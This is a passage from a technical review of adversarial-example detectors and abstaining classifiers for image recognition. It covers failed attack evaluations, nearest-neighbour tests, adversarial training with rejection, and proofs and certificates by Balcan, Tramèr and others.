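Sotgiu and several of his co-authors later contributed to *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021), which helped to show how much the original attack had missed. The paper introduced automatic checks for attacks that fail for technical reasons. One check flags an attack whose loss is still falling when it stops. Another removes the limit on the perturbation. The attack can then replace the image with any other, so if it still fails, its search must be faulty.

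The checks used 100 test images and a perturbation limit of 8/255. The original type of attack left Deep Neural Rejection with a robust accuracy of 75%, but the attack's loss was still falling for every image, and it sometimes got stuck in the reject region. With more steps and an objective that kept it out of that region, the attack reduced robust accuracy to 3%.

AutoPGD, a standard attack, reduced the defence's robust accuracy to 2% with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, so no attack designed for this defence was needed. With another common loss, AutoPGD reduced it only to 20%, so testing with that loss alone would have overestimated robustness tenfold. The second loss divides by a difference between class scores. Far from the training data, an RBF classifier's scores are nearly equal, so the division makes the attack unstable.

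Pintor and colleagues did not run the repaired attack on the last-layer version, so it is unclear whether the three-layer version keeps its small lead. With robust accuracy at only 2% or 3%, the lead would matter little at this perturbation size.

### Can an attacker copy an earlier layer?

A feedforward network computes each layer from the one before it, so an altered image that has the same activations as a clean image of another class at an early layer also has the same activations at every later layer. A detector that uses several layers is therefore no harder to fool than one that uses only the earliest of them. Matching that layer should usually be harder than matching φ, because early layers often have more units than the image has pixel values, and the attacker can't set all of them independently.

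A detector that uses an intermediate layer can still be evaded. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence that labels CIFAR-10 images from the features of an intermediate layer of a VGG network and rejects images with unusual class probabilities. They first tried to minimise the detector's score directly, which was slow and unsuccessful. They then used Sabour and colleagues' method of perturbing an image to copy the VGG features of a clean image from another class. With perturbations limited to 8/255, this fooled the classifier and the detector on every image. The defence did not use any earlier layer, so a detector on one might have caught the attack, although Borji evaded a detector on an earlier layer by adding that layer to the attack's objective.

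The general case for combining detectors is also weak. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that several combinations, including an ensemble of separately developed detectors, were not significantly harder to fool with adaptive attacks than their individual components. Adaptive adversarial examples also transferred across several defences, so an image that passes one detector is more likely to pass the next than it would be if the detectors failed independently.

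### Nearest neighbours and statistical tests at every layer

Crecchi and colleagues classify Deep Neural Rejection and the deep nearest-neighbour method of Papernot and McDaniel as versions of one design, in which a detector at each layer sends scores to a combiner. In the deep nearest-neighbour method, the combiner is a statistical test of how unusual the labels of an input's neighbours are compared with the labels of clean images' neighbours.

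*Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers By Joint Statistical Testing* (Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) argues that an adversarial image of a cat that the network labels "dog" should look like a typical cat and an atypical dog. Kernel density already tests whether the image is an atypical dog, and the paper's method also tests whether it is a typical cat.

The method works in four steps:

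1. At the input and at each layer, find the image's nearest training representations and count how many belong to each class.
2. Turn the counts into a statistic that measures how unusual they are for the predicted class, and compute another such statistic for every class that could be the true one.
3. Convert each statistic into a p-value, the share of clean images of that class with a value at least as extreme.
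4. Combine the p-values across layers and score the image as suspicious if it fits the predicted class badly and another class well.

The class that fits best in the last step can also serve as a replacement label. In the example, "dog" would get a low combined p-value and "cat" an ordinary one, so the system could return "cat" instead of rejecting the image.

Raghuram and colleagues chose statistics of this kind partly because density models work poorly with the thousands of dimensions in some layers. Their method uses only clean images. They tested it with a custom attack on detectors that use nearest neighbours across layers, and report that it matched or outperformed five earlier methods. This comparison doesn't show how well the method would resist a stronger attack.

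### Adversarial training with a reject option

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples while the network is learning and teaches it their correct labels. It has withstood repeated attacks better than the methods above. In Pang and colleagues' experiments, two adversarially trained softmax networks kept 47.8% and 53.9% accuracy under the 50-step untargeted attack at 8/255. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on clean images from 92.9% to 83.7% and 80.9%. Pintor and colleagues measured 48% accuracy for an adversarially trained network under attack, and their checks gave no sign that the attack had failed.

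Adding the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss raised Pang's two figures to 53.5% and 55.0%. These gains may not hold under stronger attacks. Tramèr and colleagues warn that many combinations of adversarial training with another defence are less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training doesn't reliably find adversarial examples, the network doesn't learn to resist the ones the attack missed.

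In 2020, Stutz and colleagues combined adversarial training with rejection. As the perturbation grows, the training target for an adversarial image moves from the correct label towards equal probabilities for all classes. This resembles the NULL label of Hosseini and colleagues, but adds no class. The system rejects an image if its largest softmax probability is below a threshold. The aim is to keep the network's confidence low beyond the perturbations used in training, so that the system also rejects larger and unfamiliar attacks.

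Pintor and colleagues ran AutoPGD on this network with an L∞ limit of 8/255 and measured a robust accuracy of 90%. This figure is unreliable because the attack also failed on all ten images they tested without any perturbation limit. These failures show that the attacks could not measure the defence's robustness, not that the defence is broken. On five other robust networks, the unlimited attack failed on two to five images out of ten, a milder sign of the same problem.

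In 2022, Pang and colleagues proposed a rejection rule that uses two scores, the largest softmax probability and a trained estimate of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. When the largest probability is above one half, the correct class's probability is above one half if the prediction is right and below one half if it is wrong. Knowing the correct class's probability would therefore separate right predictions from wrong ones perfectly. In use, the correct class is unknown and its probability can only be estimated, so the protection depends on how accurate the estimate remains under attack.

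Both methods reject inputs based on confidence and do not test whether φ(x′) lies near training representations. Their success would therefore be evidence for adversarial training or learned confidence, not for density.

Adversarial training could also help a density detector if it made small pixel changes move φ(x′) less, because fewer adversarial images would then reach the dense parts of a wrong class. There is little evidence on this so far. Borji's attack evaded a detector on an adversarially trained network, but it used much larger changes than such training prepares a network for. A direct test would put a density detector on an adversarially trained network, attack both together within the limit used in training, and compare the result with the network's accuracy without the detector.

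## What has been proved about classifiers that may abstain?

A proof, unlike an experiment, covers every attack that meets its assumptions, including those not yet invented. The result most favourable to density detectors is in *An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020), which studies a nearest-neighbour detector in the last hidden layer.

### An attacker confined to a random line

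The attacker can move an image's representation φ(x) any distance by making an imperceptible change to the image, but only within a random low-dimensional subspace. In the simplest case, this subspace is a line through φ(x) in a random direction. The attacker knows the classifier, the image and the line, and may pick any point on the line.

A classifier that must always answer is vulnerable to this attacker, however well separated the classes are. For any data distribution, any division of feature space into two or more classes and any δ > 0, there is a class in which, for at least a share 1 − δ of the examples, the random direction has probability at least ½ − δ of containing a point with a different label.

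The proof uses a very large ball around the origin. The classes fill the ball, so at least one of them takes up no more than half of it, and a random point in the ball has at least an even chance of getting a label other than that class. If the ball is large enough, centring it on φ(x) instead of the origin hardly changes this. The direction from φ(x) to a random point in the ball is random, so at least about half of all directions lead to a wrong label.

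An ordinary linear final layer does even worse. As the representation moves along a line in direction v, the logit of class k changes at the constant rate wₖ · v. Far enough in direction v, the classifier predicts the class with the highest rate, and far enough in the opposite direction, it predicts the class with the lowest rate. These are different classes, so at least one of the two predictions is wrong.

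### Why abstaining helps in high dimensions

Balcan and colleagues then let the classifier abstain. It finds the training representation nearest to the input's representation and returns its label if the distance is below a limit ρ. Otherwise it rejects the input. To get a wrong label, the attacker now has to move the input's representation closer than ρ to a training representation of another class.

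A random line rarely hits a small distant ball. In two dimensions, it hits a disc of radius 1 centred 10 units away 6.4% of the time. In three dimensions, it hits a ball of the same size at the same distance 0.5% of the time. In general, the directions that hit the ball form a narrow double cone, whose share of all directions in d dimensions is at most (ρ/r)^(d−1), where r is the distance to the ball's centre. With n training images, all those of other classes at least r away, the attacker succeeds with probability at most

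n · (ρ/r)^(d−1)

For 512 features, 50,000 training images and ρ/r = 0.1, the bound is about 10⁻⁵⁰⁶. The classes don't have to be far apart. At ρ/r = 0.97 the bound is 0.9%, but at 0.98 it exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. If the attacker controls a random subspace of q dimensions instead of a line, the exponent falls to d − q, apart from constants.

The classifier must also accept most clean images, so nearly every new clean image needs a training representation within ρ of its own. Suppose N balls of radius ρ/2 cover a share 1 − δ of the clean representations, and each ball holds at least a share β. With n ≥ (1/β) ln(N/γ) training images, every ball contains at least one training representation with probability at least 1 − γ. Any two points in the same ball are at most ρ apart, so the classifier then rejects at most a share δ of clean images. For 1,000 balls that each hold 0.1% of the data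 and γ = 0.01, about 11,500 training images are enough.

Real classes may need far more balls. Balcan and colleagues also give a bound in terms of the doubling dimension, which is D if doubling the radius of a ball around a data point multiplies the share of the data inside it by at most 2ᴰ. If D is 20 and the data span five times ρ, the bound is more than 10²⁰ training images, though fewer may be enough. More features make a random line less likely to hit a ball, but more directions of variation in the data make the clean images harder to cover.

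### Tests on CIFAR-10 representations

Balcan and colleagues tested the method on 512-dimensional representations from a ResNet-18 trained with contrastive learning, which teaches a network to give related images similar representations. Related images are altered copies of the same photograph in the self-supervised version and photographs of the same class in the supervised version. For each test image, they drew a random line and computed exactly whether the line contained a point that the classifier would accept with a wrong label.

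They also removed training images whose representations lay within a distance σ of another class. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Features and classifier | Clean images mislabelled | Attacks that succeeded | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, linear | 5.6% | 100% | none |
| Supervised, ρ = 2, no removal | 5.7% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| Supervised, ρ = 2, σ = 2 | 4.1% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
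| Supervised, ρ = 3, σ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 10.6% |
| Self-supervised, linear | 8.9% | 100% | none |
| Self-supervised, ρ = 3, no removal | 15.4% | 40.7% | 2.2% |
| Self-supervised, ρ = 3, σ = 3 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 33.4% |

The bound suggests an explanation for the 33.4%. With ρ = 2, an image is almost never vulnerable if its nearest wrong-class training representation is more than about 2.06 away, so nearly all the successful attacks must have started from images with a closer wrong-class neighbour. Removing training images near other classes removes many of these neighbours, which explains why it helps so much.

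Balcan and colleagues choose the radius ρ to minimise the attack success rate plus c times the rejection rate on clean images, where c sets how heavily rejections count. At c = 0.5, this loss for the supervised settings with removal is 6.5% with ρ = 2 and 8.1% with ρ = 3, so the smaller radius is better. At c = 0.1, the larger radius is better. They prove that when test images arrive in batches, an algorithm can learn ρ so that its average excess loss over the best fixed value shrinks towards zero.

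### Why a gradient attacker need not fit the model

These experiments moved the representations directly instead of altering images, so they don't show which points on the line a real perturbation could reach. Balcan and colleagues call their model an abstraction. It lets the attacker move φ(x) farther than a real perturbation could, but restricts the direction of the move.

An attacker who follows gradients chooses the direction in which φ(x) moves. If the Jacobian has full row rank, small image changes can shift φ(x) in every direction, so q equals d and the exponent d − q is zero. Even a single direction breaks the guarantee if it points at a wrong-class training representation. In Sabour and colleagues' attack on a 4,096-unit layer, the distance between the altered image's representation and the guide image's was on average within 12% of its original value. A random line through the original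 representation has a chance of less than 10⁻³⁷⁷⁰ of passing that close to the guide's.

Balcan and colleagues partly relax the assumption that the attacker's subspace is random. If the subspace is drawn from a distribution whose density is at most κ, the bound grows in proportion to κ. In high dimensions, the original bound is so small that the new one remains small even for a very uneven distribution. But no finite κ covers an attacker who computes the direction for each image, because the same image always gives the same direction.

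The assumption may fit better outside image recognition. Balcan and colleagues give the example of companies that manipulate a public employer rating. A company can freely change a few things, such as its ratio of managers to other staff, but neither the company nor the rating's designer chose how these changes affect the features the rating uses.

### A robust detector contains a robust classifier

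Tramèr considers the usual attacker, who may choose any perturbation up to a size ε. He proves that any detector robust up to ε can be turned into a classifier that always answers and is robust up to ε/2. The option to reject can therefore at most double the perturbation size to which a classifier is robust.

Suppose the detector accepts a clean image x with the right label, and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. An attacker sends an input z within ε/2 of x. The new classifier works as follows:

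1. Run the detector on z. If it accepts z, return its label.
2. If it rejects z, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and return that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, return a random label.

If the detector accepts z, the label is right because z is within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search must succeed, because x itself is within ε/2 of z and the detector accepts x. The search may find a different accepted input x′, but by the triangle inequality

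‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ‖x′ − z‖ + ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so the detector must have given x′ the right label too. The new classifier therefore labels z correctly.

For example, let inputs be single numbers, with x = 0 and ε = 0.4. The detector accepts inputs between −0.1 and 0.1 and rejects all others between −0.4 and 0.4. Given z = 0.2, the classifier searches from 0 to 0.4 and finds accepted inputs between 0 and 0.1, all with the right label. Any accepted input with a wrong label would lie more than 0.4 from x, outside the range searched.

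The argument applies to every clean image on which the detector is robust, so the classifier's robust risk at ε/2 is no higher than the detector's robust risk with detection at ε. The classifier's error rate on clean images is also no higher than the detector's, if rejected clean images count as errors. Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect some number of errors can correct half as many.

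The search makes the classifier impractical. Trying only two settings for each value of a CIFAR-10 image would require checking about 10⁹²⁵ inputs. Gradient descent might find an accepted input sooner, but a neural detector is not convex, so a failed search would not prove that none exists.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust up to ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust up to ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives any other input within ε/2 a different label. If the detector accepted an adversarial input x′ within ε of x, the classifier would have to give the midpoint of x and x′ the same wrong label as x′. But the midpoint is within ε/2 of x, where a robust classifier makes no mistakes. Tramèr states this result for any metric, but the proof requires a midpoint, which always exists for L2 and L∞ distances but not for every metric.

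This detector can reject many clean images, because it is guaranteed to accept one only if the classifier is robust at that image. Its clean accuracy may therefore be no higher than the classifier's robust accuracy.

Tramèr's theorem is consistent with the advantage that Balcan and colleagues found for abstaining. In Tramèr's setting, x is within ε/2 of z, so the classifier can limit its search to that distance. In Balcan and colleagues' model, the representation may have moved any distance along a line that the classifier isn't given. A search from z would have to cover the whole feature space, which contains training representations of every class.

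Other proofs about robust classifiers carry over to detectors through the reduction. If every accurate classifier for a task is vulnerable at some distance, every accurate detector for that task is vulnerable at twice that distance. The reduction does not apply to adversarial patches, because their size is usually measured by the number of neighbouring pixels changed, and this measure violates the triangle inequality, which the proof requires.

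### What the reduction says about published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims made for 14 published detectors. A paper that reports good detection at ε implicitly claims that an equally accurate, though slow, classifier exists at ε/2. For 12 of the 14 detectors, this classifier would have been more robust than the best one known at the time.

Where a paper did not report robust accuracy with detection, he calculated a lower bound by subtracting the false positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the ordinary classification error from 100%. This counts an image twice if it is involved in two kinds of error, so the paper's actual claim may be stronger. The table shows the detectors discussed in earlier sections.

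| Detector | Dataset and ε | Claimed robust accuracy with detection | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse and colleagues | MNIST, L∞ 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L∞ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | MNIST, L2 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |

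The last claim can't be right, because an L2 distance of 8.9 is more than the average distance between an MNIST digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker could often replace the image with a real digit of another class. Raghuram and colleagues had used an adaptive attack, but it was evidently too weak to find such changes. Most of the other detectors were tested only against fixed attacks. Tramèr treated these results as claims about all attacks, though the papers did not always make such claims explicitly.

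For the other claims, the theorem leaves open whether the claim is wrong or the detector's developers have made a breakthrough in robust classification without noticing. Tramèr thinks error is more likely, because robust classifiers do not seem to be limited by computation. Adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, and the failures appear on new images, which suggests that the classifiers need more data. The reduction uses the detector as it is and needs no further training data. But Tramèr acknowledges that nobody knows whether unlimited computation at test time could produce a more robust classifier.

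A claim that passes this check can still be false. One of the two detectors that passed is the random-noise detector by Roth and colleagues, and Tramèr and colleagues had already reduced its detection rate to 17%.

### A reject class with a certificate

A certified defence includes a calculation proving that no perturbation up to a given size ε can succeed on a particular image. In 2021, Sheikholeslami and colleagues trained a classifier with a reject class and certified the two together. For a certified image, every version perturbed by at most ε gets either the correct label or the reject label.

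The calculation can use interval arithmetic, which tracks the range of values each unit can take when the pixels vary by at most ε. If a unit weights two inputs by 2 and −1, and each input can vary by 0.1, its output can vary by at most 0.3. Repeating this through all layers gives ranges for the logits. The certificate must show that, for every permitted input, the larger of the correct logit and the reject logit exceeds every wrong logit.

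The reject class helps because the reject logit can rise as the correct logit falls. Suppose an attack can lower the correct logit from 3 to 1, but the reject logit rises from 1 to 3 at the same rate and the wrong logit stays at 1.5. Neither the correct logit nor the reject logit stays above 1.5, but their average is always 2, so at least one of them is always higher than the wrong logit.

Tramèr reports that certified robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 is 37% at an L∞ limit of 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. A certified classifier without a reject option, published in 2020, reached 39% and 33% at half these limits. These similar accuracies are consistent with the factor of two in the reduction, but Tramèr cautions that the comparison means less for certified defences, because with unlimited computation one could certify any robust classifier by checking every input within the limit.

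These guarantees cover well under half of the test images, and obtaining them also lowers accuracy on clean images. Applying Tramèr's converse to the certified classifier would give a slow detector that is guaranteed to label only 39% of clean images correctly at 8/255, whereas ordinary CIFAR-10 networks label over 90% correctly. The detector of Sheikholeslami and colleagues doesn't need the slow detector's search, but its training still has to balance accuracy on clean images against certified accuracy.

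Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, improved this balance by adding several reject classes. Together, several linear reject classes can cover a non-convex region, which a single one can't. Adding outputs alone did not work reliably because the network could fail to use them fully, so Baharlouei and colleagues changed the training to encourage it to use them all.

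None of these certificates measures density. They follow from bounds on how far the logits can move, wherever the training representations lie.

### Certificates from a Lipschitz constant

A limit on how fast the network's output can change also gives a certificate. If φ is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its output moves at most L times as far as its input, a perturbation of size ε moves φ(x) by at most Lε. The nearest-neighbour rule then gives no wrong label within ε as long as every wrong-class training representation is more than ρ + Lε from φ(x). This guarantee covers every direction, including those found by following gradients, but it is useful only if L is small.

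Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, apply a similar argument to the logits. Let M(x) be the margin, the largest logit minus the second largest. If the logits are L-Lipschitz in L2 distance and x′ is an adversarial version of x, then

M(x′) ≤ √2 · L · ‖x′ − x‖ − M(x)

The reason is that the attack has to reverse the order of two logits. The original class's logit is larger by at least M(x) at x, and the new class's logit is larger by at least M(x′) at x′. The difference between the two logits therefore changes by at least M(x) + M(x′), and it can change by at most √2 · L times the distance between x and x′.

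Since M(x) is never negative, a detector that rejects every input with a margin of at most √2 · Lε catches every successful attack up to ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, the threshold is 0.71. Zhang and colleagues require the detector to catch attacks on every clean image, including images that it would reject anyway. Under Tramèr's definition, those images already count as failures, so half the threshold is enough. If the detector accepts a clean image, M(x) is above 0.35, and by the inequality any adversarial version has a margin below 0.35 and is rejected.

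The guarantee is complete for networks designed to have a known, small L, but such designs cost accuracy. For ordinary networks, Zhang and colleagues describe the available bounds on L as vacuous. They therefore estimate L separately for each input. Their first detector runs a gradient attack on the input z, within a distance ε, to get a perturbed version z′. If M′ is the margin of z′ measured for z's original label, it is negative once the label has changed. The detector estimates L as (M(z) − M′)/(√2 · ε) and rejects z if

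M(z) + M′ ≤ √2 · Lε

Substituting the estimate turns the right-hand side into M(z) − M′, so the condition reduces to M′ ≤ 0. The detector rejects an input exactly when its own attack can push the input to or across the class boundary. This works on adversarial images because the original image, which has a different label, lies within ε. A perfect search would always find a label change, but a gradient attack may miss it.

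By the same reasoning, the detector falsely rejects every clean image that its attack can mislabel, which can be nearly all of them on an ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues' second detector, which also uses a nearby point with a larger margin, rejects every input that the first one does. On a CIFAR-10 network at an L2 limit of 0.5, it rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarial training reduced this to 32.2%, and the detector still detected at least 99% of the attacks.

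The results are better at small limits. On ImageNet with a vision transformer and an L2 limit of 0.1, Zhang and colleagues report a detection rate of 100% with 3.6% false positives. For a 224 by 224 image with pixel values from 0 to 1, this limit keeps the root-mean-square change below a tenth of one brightness level on the 0-to-255 scale.

Zhang and colleagues also report that between 62% and 82% of the adversarial examples in their test on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network were both rejected and formally certified. The certificate holds if the estimate of L is at least as large as a value computed from the adversarial image and its clean original. A deployed detector can't check this condition because it receives only one of the two images. The percentages therefore apply to the attacks in the test and are not a guaranteed detection rate for future attacks.

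### Inputs with no clean original nearby

Some proved guarantees hold even when an adversarial input is far from any clean one. Balcan and colleagues cite 2020 work by Goldwasser and colleagues that gives guarantees for inputs from an arbitrary adversarial distribution, but the learner must receive the unlabelled test inputs in advance.

In another line of theory, the learner receives inputs one at a time. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (2025) studies sequences in which an adversary chooses some of the inputs, and seeks to limit how often the learner abstains while allowing no wrong labels. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) continues this work with upper and lower bounds. The adversary in this setting chooses whole inputs instead of perturbing a given image, so the bounds don't give a detection rate at a given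 ε.
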